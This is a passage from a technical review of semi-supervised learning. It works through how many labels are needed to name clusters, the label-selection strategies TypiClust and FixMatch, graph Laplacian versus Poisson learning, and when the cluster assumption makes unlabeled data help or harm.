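The abstract gives this result as an "Ω(*K* log *K*)" bound, as does the abstract of the conference version, *The Sample Complexity of Semi-Supervised Learning with Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018). Ω usually marks a lower bound, so a reader would think that no method can work with fewer labels. The theorems prove that this many labels are enough, which is usually written O(*K* log *K*), and Dan and colleagues correctly call their results upper bounds in the body of the paper. The coupon collector's problem does give a lower bound of the same order,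 but only for labels drawn at random. Someone who can choose which points to label needs only *K* − 1 labels when the clusters are pure.

For ten clusters, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.8, the formula gives about 1,540 labels. A gap of 0.8 could mean that each cluster is 90% one class and 10% another, or 82% one class and 2% each of the other nine. In both cases, though, a direct calculation of the vote shows that seven labels per cluster, or 70 in all, are enough to name all ten clusters correctly about 97% of the time. If the labels fall at random across the clusters, about 100 are enough for 95% confidence.

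The bound is roughly fifteen times too high in this example. Part of the excess comes from allowing for an uneven spread of labels across clusters. If someone can choose how many labels to collect from each cluster, the theorem requires only 59 per cluster, or 590 in total. The rest of the excess comes mostly from requiring all 100 class shares to be accurate. The formula is useful for showing how the requirement grows with *K* and Δ, but not for deciding how many labels to collect.

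### Scoring whole namings

The other method, maximum likelihood, compares complete namings instead of naming each cluster separately. It adds up the log probabilities of the labeled examples under each naming and picks the naming with the highest total. This is the many-class version of Castelli and Cover's likelihood-ratio test, with the distributions estimated from the unlabeled data.

Nobody has to try all *K*! namings to find it. The total breaks up into a table with a row for each class and a column for each cluster, where each entry adds up how well the labeled examples of that class fit that cluster. Suppose three classes give these scores:

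| Labeled examples | Fit to cluster A | Fit to cluster B | Fit to cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −4 | −5 | −12 |
| Dogs | −3 | −9 | −10 |
| Foxes | −11 | −10 | −2 |

If each class were matched to its best cluster, cats and dogs would both get A. A valid naming uses one entry from each row and each column, and the best one gives A to dogs, B to cats and C to foxes, for a total of −10. Swapping cats and dogs gives −15, because moving dogs from A to B lowers the score much more than moving cats does. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best naming of *K* clusters in on the order of *K*³ steps, or about a thousand for ten clusters.

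Dan and colleagues also try assigning each class its best cluster without a matching step. This is easier to program, but it can produce collisions like the one above.

A class with no labeled examples has a row of zeros, so matching assigns it by elimination to whichever cluster the other classes leave. Matching can also name a cluster correctly when most of its examples belong to another class. Suppose A is 80% cats and 20% dogs, B is 55% cats and 45% dogs, and the two are equally large. With enough labels, majority vote calls both clusters "cats", while one-to-one matching calls A "cats" and B "dogs", because that naming is right for 62.5% of examples and the reverse is right for only 37.5%.

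Maximum likelihood has its own gap condition, which is that a labeled example must on average score higher under the right naming than under every wrong one. The difference can be negative only if the estimated distributions are wrong, and in that case more labels make the error more certain. The sufficient number of labels again grows like *K* log(*K*/δ), but the constant depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on the gap. Dan and colleagues could not simplify that constant, so this method has no counterpart to the figure of 1,540.

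They compared majority vote with the likelihood rule on a pair of overlapping Gaussians. As the centers move together, the number of labels each method needs grows in proportion to one over the squared separation, but majority vote needs about four times as many. Most of the difference comes from voting separately in each cluster, which leaves each vote with half the labels and requires both results to be right. The pooled two-class vote in the previous section needs only about 1.6 times as many labels as the likelihood rule.

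### How many labels the experiments took

Dan and colleagues simulated mixtures with 2, 4, 9 and 16 classes at several degrees of overlap and measured how often each method matched classes to clusters correctly. They added labeled examples three at a time, up to 99, and repeated each setting 50 times. In some runs they gave the methods a distorted version of the mixture, with shifted centers and variances halved or doubled. On most of the simulated data, maximum likelihood found the correct matching almost every time with fewer than 20 labels. With 16 classes, the hardest case, it was the only method to succeed more than half the time. It also handled overlap and distorted mixtures better than the other methods did.

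An experiment on real data used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each label changed to a wrong digit with probability 0.1. Maximum likelihood still recovered the names of all ten clusters almost perfectly with fewer than 40 labels. Elimination probably helped, because the labeled images were chosen at random. Forty random labels leave out at least one digit about 14% of the time, and majority vote can't name a cluster that has no labels. But they leave out two or more digits less than 1% of the time, and a method that matches all the clusters to digits at once can give a single leftover digit to the leftover cluster.

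These results do not contradict the figure of 1,540, which is a sufficient number for a weaker method. They do depend on unusually good clusters, though. Dan and colleagues fitted a separate distribution to each digit, so the partition already reflected the true classes, and the experiment tested only the naming. A program that has to find the ten groups in unlabeled images may split the sevens in two and merge the fours with the nines, and no choice of names would then be right. (Even with a correct naming, their theory allows for an error that never goes away when the learned regions differ from the true ones.)

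### When rules rule out some of the namings

Unlabeled data sometimes comes with rules that the right labels must satisfy. For example, a program that reads handwritten sums may be given the total for each picture but not the digits. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which recognizes symbols in raw data, with logical rules about those symbols. The network can satisfy every rule and still assign the wrong labels, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, worked out how many ground-truth labels are needed to choose among the labelings that satisfy the rules.

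In their main example, a network sorts images into four groups, W, X, Y and Z, which stand for the digits 0 to 3 in some order. There are two rules: W + Z = 3 and X + Y = 3. Of the 24 ways to assign the digits, eight satisfy both rules. Written in the order WXYZ, they are

0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210

The intended labeling is 0123. Learning that W is 0 leaves only 0123 and 0213, because Z must then be 3 and the digits 1 and 2 can go to X and Y in either order. Learning that X is 1 rules out 0213. So two labels are enough with the rules, compared with three without them.

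Listing the labelings left after one answer gives two, which matches the worked examples in Takemura and colleagues' paper. Their introduction gives the number as four, which would be right if two groups could share a digit. In that case, 16 labelings would satisfy the rules at the start, and one answer would reduce them to four.

The choice of which two groups to label matters. Once W has a label, the first rule determines Z, so a label for Z adds nothing. Someone who picks groups at random without repeats has a two-in-three chance of needing only two labels, and otherwise needs three.

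The general lower bound comes from counting. If each answer can take *r* values, then *q* answers can distinguish at most *r*^*q* labelings. So if the rules leave *k* + 1 labelings, the intended one and *k* shortcuts, guaranteeing the right choice takes at least

log_*r*(*k* + 1)

labels, rounded up to a whole number. In the example, log₄ 8 is 1.5, so two labels are necessary as well as sufficient. The bound is often out of reach, because an answer that uses up a name leaves fewer possible values for the next one. For ten clusters with no rules, log₁₀(10!) is about 6.6, which gives a bound of seven labels, but naming the clusters takes nine.

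A person needs at most one label for each group on which the surviving labelings disagree, which is all four groups in the example. When each name belongs to exactly one group, one label fewer is always enough, because only one name remains for the last group.

Rules can also leave ambiguities that a check based on swaps would miss. Suppose there are three groups, and the rules require each group's number to be one more than the previous group's, with 0 following 2. Three assignments satisfy the rules: 012, 120 and 201. Swapping any two numbers in one of these assignments breaks a rule, but rotating all three does not. One label removes the ambiguity, because knowing any group's number determines the others.

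### Which groups to ask about

Takemura and colleagues propose always asking about the group to which the remaining labelings give the largest number of different names. They prove that this takes no more labels than there are shortcuts or disputed groups, whichever is smaller. They illustrate the method on the four-digit example but do not test it on larger problems. Their rough estimate for groups chosen at random is about 20 labels in the same example, which is far too high. The average is three even with repeats, because the first label settles one pair of groups and each later draw has an even chance of coming from the other pair.

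Their label-selection experiments tested a different strategy, a targeted method, on eight benchmark tasks. The method finds a wrong labeling that is still possible, picks a group that it names wrongly, and sets that group's correct name. It repeats this until only the intended labeling is left. The comparison method sets the correct names of groups chosen at random. Several groups could share a name in these tests, which leaves more wrong labelings to rule out. The table shows how many names each method had to set.

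| Task | Groups to name | Targeted choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (visual patterns) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (objects in a scene) | 8 | failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | failed | failed |

On the arithmetic tasks, one or two names were enough, because each name determines others through the sums. On the visual and driving tasks, the rules helped very little, and the successful runs fixed all or nearly all of the names. Deliberately choosing which names to fix showed no consistent advantage. The failures more likely reflect how the search ran than a real shortage of labels, because by the paper's own upper bound, fixing the name of every group must leave a single labeling. The visual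 and driving results may also overstate the difficulty, because Takemura and colleagues encoded only two to eight hand-made examples for each task, and a full dataset would rule out more labelings.

In this framework, each answer gives the correct name for a whole group. A label on a single image is weaker evidence if the network sometimes puts images in the wrong group, so a real system would need labels on several images, as in the voting methods above.

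A label given before training acts as one more rule and can change which groups the network learns, while a label given afterward can only rename the groups that exist. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that renaming works only if the network has learned the right concepts in a shuffled order, possibly on a different scale. If the network has merged two digits into one symbol, renaming cannot separate them.

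The same review describes how much the number of labels needed can vary when people supply them during training. If the concepts form well-separated clusters in the network's internal representation, one labeled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labeling the concepts throughout the data. That is close to the *K* − 1 labels needed for pure clusters. But a sufficiently flexible network may identify a concept correctly only in the combinations that people have labeled. Ruling that out could require labels for every combination, and 21 yes/no concepts have more than two million. A network that processes each object separately avoids much of this labeling, because what it learns about an object in one scene carries over to others.

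### Matching continuous variables to human concepts

Instead of categories, an unsupervised method may find quantities, such as an object's position, its rotation and the color of the light on it. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) study this case in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*. They start from causal representation learning, a family of methods that try to recover the variables that generated a dataset. Under suitable assumptions, these methods find the right variables but not their order, and each variable's scale may be stretched, bent or reversed.

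With *d* learned variables and *d* human concepts, the permutation therefore pairs variables with concepts instead of clusters with classes. Each pair also needs a function that converts the learned variable to the human scale. For example, if variable 7 tracks horizontal position, someone has to discover this and then find out which of its values mean "left". Reversing a single scale is the continuous counterpart of the sign ambiguity.

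A labeled example in this setting gives the values of all *d* concepts at once. For each concept, the method of Fokkema and colleagues fits a regression that predicts the concept from all the learned variables together. It can expand each variable into *p* features, such as pieces of a smooth curve, to allow curved relationships. The Group Lasso penalty pushes all of an irrelevant variable's coefficients toward zero together. The size of each remaining coefficient group measures how much the concept depends on that variable. These sizes form a table of concepts against variables, and a matching step picks the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, as in the maximum-likelihood method for clusters. The regressions also estimate the conversion functions.

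For this method they prove that the whole pairing is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough labeled examples and not too much correlation between the learned variables. Writing σ for the size of the noise in the concept values and *E* for half the size of the smallest true block of coefficients, the sufficient number of examples is

*n* ≥ 64*c*²σ²(*p* + √(8*p* log(*d*/δ)) + 8 log(*d*/δ)) / *E*²

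Here *c* is 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and grows without limit as the permitted correlation approaches 1/14. With ten variables, one feature each, δ = 0.05 and true coefficients ten times the noise, the formula gives about 130 examples for uncorrelated variables. Allowing correlations up to 1/28, which most researchers would consider negligible, raises that to about 2,500. In simulations, the method also worked with much stronger correlations than the theorem allows.

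The number of variables, *d*, has much less effect. Going from 10 variables to 1,000 raises the number of examples needed from 130 to only about 230, because *d* appears only inside a logarithm. But each example then requires 1,000 values instead of 10, so the total number of human answers grows like *d* log *d*, the same order as for naming clusters with random labels.

Fokkema and colleagues also offer a more flexible version that does not fix the number of features in advance. They prove that it eventually finds the right pairing as the number of labeled examples grows, but they do not say how many examples are enough.

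The experiments used four neural-network methods to learn the variables, and the table below covers three of them: DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE. The two datasets were a simulation with ten underlying variables and a set of rendered images of 3D objects that differed in shape, position, rotation and color. The table gives the average share of variables paired with the wrong concept when the method used no extra features. For comparison, pairing ten variables at random gets 90% of them wrong on average.

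| Learned variables | 10 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulation | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, simulation | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| iVAE, images | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| CITRIS-VAE, images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |

On the images, a separate approach that trained a neural network on each learned variable needed somewhat fewer labels for CITRIS-VAE but took about a hundred times as much computing time. With 20 examples, it got 11% of pairings wrong.

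The quality of the learned variables made the largest difference. On the same simulated data, 20 labeled examples were enough to pair the DMS-VAE variables correctly, while the iVAE variables still had a few pairing errors with 1,000. With 10,000 examples, the method paired every variable correctly in both cases, but the paired iVAE variables explained 28% of the variation in the human concepts, compared with 77% for DMS-VAE.

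## Choosing which examples to label

The counts so far mostly assume that someone draws the examples to label at random. A person with only a few labels to spend can often do better by choosing the examples, but the best choice depends on what the labels are for. Four common policies are:

- drawing examples at random from the whole dataset
- drawing one example at random from each cluster
- taking the most typical example of each cluster, from the part where the data are densest
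- taking the examples that the current model is least sure of

Active learning is the study of how a program should choose the examples that people label. Researchers have traditionally preferred examples the model is uncertain about, because labeling those seems most informative. Such examples are useful for refining a boundary, but they are a poor choice for orienting a partition.

### Why the purpose matters

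The best examples to label for orientation are those the partition has most likely put in the right group, because a misplaced example supports the wrong orientation. Suppose two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds with unit variance and centers at +2 and −2, and the partition splits them at zero, the best boundary. It misplaces 2.3% of randomly drawn examples, but only about 0.03% of examples at the center of either cloud. Labeling an example exactly on the boundary gives no information about orientation.

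The table compares the policies on this example and on a second one, where ten equally common classes each form a pure cluster and must be named using ten labels.

| Policy | Two clouds: chance that one anchor points the wrong way | Ten clusters: classes that ten labels reach |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.3% | 6.5 on average |
| Random within each cluster | 2.3% | 10 |
| Most typical of each cluster | 0.03% | 10 |
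| Least sure | 50% | no guarantee |

Typical examples have this advantage only if the data are sparser between the classes. In the earlier Gaussian example, with centers at +1 and −1, the classes overlap so much that the data are densest at the boundary. The example in the densest part of each cluster is therefore almost useless as an anchor. An example at the cluster's average position is better. It gives the wrong orientation 8.8% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a random example.

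Uncertain examples are better for locating a boundary. Suppose statements have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every statement above some unknown cutoff is true. Labeling the statement in the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time, so ten labels place the cutoff within about 0.1% of the scale. Ten random labels typically leave a range of about 18%.

But halving works only if you already know that high scores mean "true". Otherwise, finding that the middle statement is true doesn't show which half contains the cutoff. One label near either end of the scale settles the direction, so it makes sense to label a clear case first and doubtful cases later.

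### The best policy reverses as the budget grows

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that a similar reversal happens whenever a program learns a classifier. They start with a simple model that divides the data into an easy region and a hard one, which the program learns separately. In their example, the easy region holds 80% of the data, and its error falls like e^(−*m*) with *m* labels. The hard region holds the rest, and each label there has a tenth of the effect.

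Suppose each region gets labels in proportion to its size. With one label in total, a little extra labeling removes about 18 times as much error in the easy region as in the hard one. With ten labels, it removes about 60 times as much in the hard region, because the easy region has hardly any error left. The better region to label switches from easy to hard at about 4.7 labels. Hacohen and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such switch whenever the error falls exponentially as labels are added.

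TypiClust, a method for small labeling budgets, has three steps. First, a neural network learns features from the unlabeled images. A clustering algorithm then divides the images into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus new labels to be added. Finally, the method picks the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no labeled images yet. The most typical image is the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors.

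One of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With labels for ten images chosen by TypiClust, a semi-supervised method called FlexMatch reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points more than with ten random images. Much of that gap is probably due to classes missing from the random sets. Ten random draws miss 3.5 of the ten classes on average, and a classifier can't assign images to a class that has no labels, so even perfect clusters would give only about 65% accuracy. But TypiClust also did far better than random sets with one image from each class, so missing classes don't explain the whole gap.

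Hacohen and colleagues then tried leaving out parts of the method. Choosing a random image from each cluster gave worse results than choosing the most typical one. Choosing the most typical images without clustering also gave worse results, because these images tend to be near copies of one another.

To test whether uncertain examples do badly only because a network trained on ten labels cannot identify them, Hacohen and colleagues measured uncertainty with a network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels. With few labels, the examples this network was least sure of were an even worse choice than those picked by ordinary uncertainty methods. The researchers suggest that ordinary methods estimate uncertainty so poorly that their choices are closer to random. With many labels, the more accurate measure worked well.

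TypiClust falls behind when labels are plentiful. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), reports that choosing the least typical examples beats random sampling at high budgets. The budget at which to switch strategies depends on the task. In the low-budget experiments, each round added an average of one to ten labels per class.

### One label per class

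An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of examples can matter even when every class has a label. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that trains an image classifier on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. The classifier predicts a label for a slightly altered copy of each unlabeled image. If it is at least 95% confident, the method trains it to give that label to a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

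The FixMatch paper drew four random sets of ten labeled CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, and trained on each set four times. Accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, with a median of 64.28%. Results varied less within a set. For example, all four runs on one set reached between 61% and 67%, and all four on another reached between 68% and 75%.

Sohn and colleagues suspected that some of the images were poor examples of their class. They took an existing ranking of the training images from most to least representative, divided it into eight equal bands, and drew one image per class from each band. Training on the most representative images gave a median accuracy of 78% and a maximum of 84%. Images from the middle gave 65%, and the outliers gave 10%, the same as guessing.

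Nobody could use this ranking to choose labels in practice, because it came from models trained on every label in the dataset. TypiClust looks for typical images without using any labels. The results also suggest that typical images help mainly by avoiding bad sets of examples, since the best run with random images did slightly better than the best run with typical ones.

Some of the variation comes from the random seed rather than the choice of images. With a single fixed set of 40 labels, five runs that differed only in their seeds had error rates from 5.5% to 13.3%. A bad anchor can do more damage in FixMatch than in a vote over a fixed partition. FixMatch uses its own confident predictions as labels, so an unusual image can lead it to learn the wrong groups as well as the wrong names.

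### Newer methods with pretrained features

Sohn and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Many newer methods start with features a large model learned from other images, so the classes may form clean clusters before anyone labels an example.

Yann, Zhang and Xing (2025), in *SemiOccam*, fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained image model. The error rate was 3.51% with four randomly chosen labels per class and 3.45% with 400. We would expect such a small difference if the labels do little more than name the clusters. A standard classification layer on the same features had an error rate of 51.05% with four labels per class and 3.75% with 400.

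The method did worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where its error rate was 26.59% with four labels per class and 21.21% with 100 labels per class. Yann and colleagues compare their results with those of methods such as FlexMatch, which had an error rate of 4.97% on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class. FlexMatch did not use pretrained features in that comparison, so the difference does not show that the mixture model makes better use of labels.

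Some methods are unreliable with one label per class, even when they use pretrained features. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) tested several methods on Resisc45, a collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes. The table gives their accuracy with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

| Method | One label per class | Two labels per class |
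|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 59.5% | 72.2% |
| FixMatch | 51.4% | 79.5% |
| FlexMatch | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| SoftMatch | 78.7% | 83.7% |
| FineSSL | 74.2% | 84.7% |

With one label per class, FixMatch and FlexMatch did worse than a method that ignored the unlabeled images, but with two labels per class, all four semi-supervised methods outperformed that method.

### Why spreading labels over a graph can fail

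Some methods skip clustering and spread each label to similar examples. They build a similarity graph, in which each example is a point and weighted lines connect similar examples. In Laplacian regularization, labeled points keep their labels, coded as +1 or −1, and every other point takes the weighted average of its neighbors' values. The sign of a point's value determines its class.

Nadler, Srebro and Zhou showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (2009) that the graph Laplacian method breaks down when there are only a few labels and a very large number of unlabeled points. If the data have two or more dimensions, almost every point gets nearly the same value, with sharp spikes at the labeled points.

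This happens because the method finds the smoothest function that matches the labels, measuring roughness by adding up the squared slope over the data. A spike of radius ε has a slope of about 1/ε, but in *d* dimensions it covers a volume of only about ε^*d*, so its roughness is about ε^(*d* − 2). With three or more dimensions, this shrinks to zero as the spike narrows, so the smoothest solution is a constant with a spike at each label. In two dimensions, a spike of a different shape has the same effect.

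A point's value equals the average of the first labels reached by random walks on the graph from that point. When labels are very rare, a walk takes so long to reach one that its starting point no longer affects which label it reaches first.

In one example, Nadler and colleagues sampled 3,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in the plane, with centers four units apart, and labeled two points in each cloud. The best possible boundary misclassifies about 2.3% of such data, but classifying points by the sign of the value each was assigned gave an error rate of 45%. The values still separated the two groups, but not at zero, so a better cutoff gave sensible results.

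*Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Laplacian learning gives each image ten values, one per digit, and assigns the digit with the largest value. With one label per digit, it classified only 16.1% of images correctly. The values are nearly constant across images, at an average of the labels weighted by how strongly each labeled image is connected to its neighbors. The digit with the best-connected labeled image therefore has the largest value for almost every image. Subtracting this average before choosing the digit raised accuracy to 85.9% with the same ten labels.

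Poisson learning builds a similar correction into the method. It starts random walks at the labeled points, and each walk adds its label to every point it visits. In the long run, the walks visit each point equally often wherever they started, so only the early visits are informative. Subtracting the average label, ȳ, from each label cancels the later visits. The resulting values *u* satisfy

Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ(*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ⱼ)) = *y*ᵢ − ȳ at labeled points, and 0 at all other points

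where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the line between points *i* and *j*. The table shows average accuracy with one label per class over 100 random choices of labels. FashionMNIST is a collection of clothing images.

| Dataset | Laplacian learning | Poisson learning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.1% | 90.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 40.7% |

Laplacian learning reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST with 16 labels per digit, so it can work well with a moderate number of labels. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) gives a rough condition. The labeled share of the data must be much larger than ε². Here ε is the distance over which the graph connects points, as a fraction of the width of the data. A random walk with steps of length ε takes about 1/ε² steps to cross the data, and it must reach a label well before then.

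Poisson learning is still a common starting point when labels are very scarce. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (2025) generalizes it into a method designed to tolerate wrong labels. *Quantum-Informed Regularized Poisson Learning for Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classification* (2026) also builds on it.

### Rare classes

Random draws often miss rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the data, 50 random labels have a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including no example of it. It takes 299 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

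If the rare class forms its own cluster, labeling one well-chosen example can identify it. But TypiClust gives priority to the largest clusters, so it can miss a small one. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, it still did better than other methods when few labels were available. Overall accuracy is a poor check for this problem, though, since a classifier that ignores a class making up 1% of the data loses only one percentage point.

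Someone who cares about a rare class can divide the data into more clusters than there are classes and label some of the small, dense ones. Searching for likely examples, for instance by keyword, can also work.

### When missing labels carry information

Sometimes the people who label examples also decide which ones to skip. For example, a doctor might diagnose the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones blank. The skipped cases then tend to lie near the boundary between the classes, so they help locate it.

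In *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how much this can help when each class has an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do. Suppose two equally common kinds of phone call last one minute and four minutes on average. The best boundary between them is then about 1.85 minutes. If people are more likely to leave a call unlabeled when it could be either kind, labels are most likely to be missing at that length.

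The main theorem adds up the Fisher information about the boundary:

partly labeled data = fully labeled data − loss from missing labels + gain from the pattern of missing labels

A partly labeled sample can produce a more accurate classifier than a fully labeled one if the information gained from which examples were skipped outweighs the information lost with their labels, in the respects that affect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues find that this happens in some cases but not others. They assume that the learner correctly models how uncertainty affects skipping.

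The pattern of missing labels can refine a boundary but cannot orient a partition. In their model, people are equally likely to skip an example that has a 90% chance of being in class 1 and one that has a 90% chance of being in class 2, so swapping the class names leaves the pattern unchanged. The pattern is also uninformative if a researcher picks ten examples and nobody sees the rest, because the missing labels then reflect only the researcher's choice.

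### Spending ten labels

With ten classes, each label should go to the most typical example of a different cluster. With two classes, there are labels to spare, and a reasonable procedure is:

1. Divide the data into eight clusters, using pretrained features if they are available. Having more clusters than classes spreads the labels over different kinds of examples.
2. Label the most typical example of each cluster, including the small ones. If the person labeling can't tell, record that and move on to the next most typical example in the same cluster.
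3. Count how many of the eight labels favor each orientation of the two-class partition. If at least seven agree, adopt that orientation. Labels that were equally likely to favor either orientation would agree this strongly only about 7% of the time. If the vote is closer, test the partition before orienting it.
4. Use the last two labels on examples that rival partitions classify differently. If there is only one candidate partition, use them on second examples from clusters whose labels went against the majority, or from the smallest clusters if there were none.

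## Testing whether the clusters are the right ones

The label counts so far are useful only if the clusters match the classes at least roughly. Semi-supervised methods usually rely on the *cluster assumption* that examples in the same cluster probably belong to the same class.

### The cluster assumption

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, restate a precise version by Philippe Rigollet. Choose a density level *t* and keep only the regions where the data are denser than that:

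*L*(*t*) = {*x* : *p*(*x*) > *t*}

These regions form separate connected pieces once we remove any thin bridges between them. We assume that within each piece, the same class is more probable at every point.

A cluster can satisfy the assumption and still contain both true and false statements. If 60% of the statements are true at every point of a cluster, "true" is the best label throughout, and the other 40% count toward the Bayes error. One class may also cover several clusters. The assumption fails when most statements are true in one part of a cluster and most are false in another.

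Unlabeled data cannot confirm the assumption, because it concerns how the labels relate to the clusters. Suppose political statements form four equal, well-separated clumps: true left-wing, false left-wing, true right-wing and false right-wing. Each clump has a single best label, so the assumption holds for the four clumps. But a program that must produce two groups may divide the statements into left-wing and right-wing. Each group would then be half true and half false, so the assumption would fail for these groups and the agreement rate would be one half.

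Dan and colleagues include this kind of mismatch in their bound on the error of a correctly named partition:

error ≤ *R\** + *C r*ₘ + *C W*₁(Λ, Λ\*)

Here Λ\* is the true mixture of class distributions, and Λ is the mixture a learner would reach with unlimited unlabeled data. The term *r*ₘ is the error from having only *m* unlabeled examples, and it shrinks to zero as *m* grows. *C* is a constant that depends on the number of classes and on the true mixture.

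*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that weight must move between components to turn one mixture into the other. Two components are a distance of 0 apart if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the political example, each of the program's groups shares half its content with each class, so every move covers a distance of ½ and *W*₁ = ½. The two mixtures still produce identical unlabeled data.

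The bound assumes that the groups are already named correctly, so more orienting labels can't reduce the last term, which Dan and colleagues call irreducible. This term is only an upper limit, though, because a mixture with the wrong shapes can still put the boundary in the right place. It also can't serve as a test, because computing *W*₁ requires the true class distributions.

### When unlabeled data help, and when they do harm

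Ben-David and colleagues asked how much unlabeled data can help a learner that assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the data. In their simplest case, each example has a score, and an unknown cutoff separates the two classes. They suppose the learner knows the exact distribution of scores, including its clusters.

Stretching the scale where scores are crowded and squeezing it where they are sparse can spread the scores evenly, which removes the clusters. The learning problem stays exactly as hard, because each cutoff on the old scale corresponds to one on the new scale, and the share of examples between any two cutoffs is unchanged. So knowing where the clusters are does not help find the cutoff unless something links the two.

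Knowing the distribution still helps a little, because the learner can then place the cutoff at the median of the data between the nearest labeled examples of the two classes, instead of at one of those examples. To be 95% sure of an error rate below 5%, 60 labels are enough without the distribution and 37 with it. As the required confidence rises, the ratio of these two label counts approaches two.

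Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the saving is never more than a constant factor, whatever kind of rule the learner is looking for. According to Mey and Loog, later work found this essentially true when the set of possible rules has limited complexity and includes one that fits the labels perfectly, although the constant can be large for complex sets. The conjecture is false in general. In one counterexample, each example is a string of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at one unknown position. If the learner sees from unlabeled data that most positions are almost always zero, it can ignore the rules that copy those positions, while a learner with only labeled examples has too many rules to choose from.

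Ben-David and colleagues also show that putting the boundary where the data are sparsest, a common method, can fail even when each class forms a single clump. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The best cutoff is about 1.66, but the data are sparsest at about 2.36. Using the sparsest point as the cutoff raises the error rate from 8.5% to 10.7%. (The paper gives 17% and 21%, which are sums of the two classes' error rates rather than averages.) In another example, with two triangular distributions, the sparsest point has twice the error rate of the best cutoff.

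Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, work out when unlabeled data help, given that the cluster assumption is true. Their method puts two points in the same group if a chain of closely spaced unlabeled points connects them and the density changes only gradually along the chain. Whether this works depends on how large the gap between clusters is relative to the typical distance between neighboring points.

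For example, a hundred labeled points scattered over a square one unit wide are about 0.1 apart, and a million unlabeled points are about 0.001 apart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the possibilities are:

| Gap between clusters | Who can find it | Do unlabeled data help? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Anyone with the labeled points | No |
| 0.03 | Only someone with the unlabeled points | Yes |
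| 0.0001 | Nobody | No |

In the middle case, knowing the clusters can make the error fall exponentially with the number of labels *n*, because the learner only has to name each cluster. In two dimensions, no method that uses only labeled points can guarantee an error that falls faster than about 1/√*n*. Unlabeled data can also help when clusters overlap, because the density jumps at the edges of the overlap.

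When the gap is too small to find, Singh and colleagues' method for predicting continuous quantities does about as well as the best guarantee for labeled data alone. This result depends on the cluster assumption. Without it, adding unlabeled data can make a classifier worse. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) traces this effect to bias, the part of the error that comes from the model and does not go away with more data.

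The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose statements have two measured features, length and plausibility, and form four equal round clumps of unit variance, centered at +3 or −3 on length and +1 or −1 on plausibility. The true statements are those in the two more plausible clumps. A researcher wrongly models each class as one round cloud. When the model is fitted to labeled data alone, the clouds are centered at +1 and −1 on plausibility, and the classifier errs on about 16% of statements, which is the Bayes error.

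Now the researcher adds a huge number of unlabeled statements and fits the model to all the data by maximum likelihood. The fit depends almost entirely on how well the two clouds match where the data lie, and they match best when one covers the short statements and the other covers the long ones, so the error rate rises to about 50%. A model with two clouds per class would not have this problem.

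### A few anchors settle the sign but not the quality

Suppose nine of ten randomly drawn anchors favor the same orientation. If every agreement rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance that this orientation is wrong is only 0.6%. But the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 56% to 99.7%, so the vote is consistent with both a nearly perfect partition and one that is wrong on more than 40% of statements.

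Measuring the agreement rate takes far more labels than finding the sign. When the true rate is 90%, three anchors are enough to find the sign, but estimating the rate takes about 35 anchors to get within 10 percentage points, about 140 to get within 5, and about 860 to get within 2.

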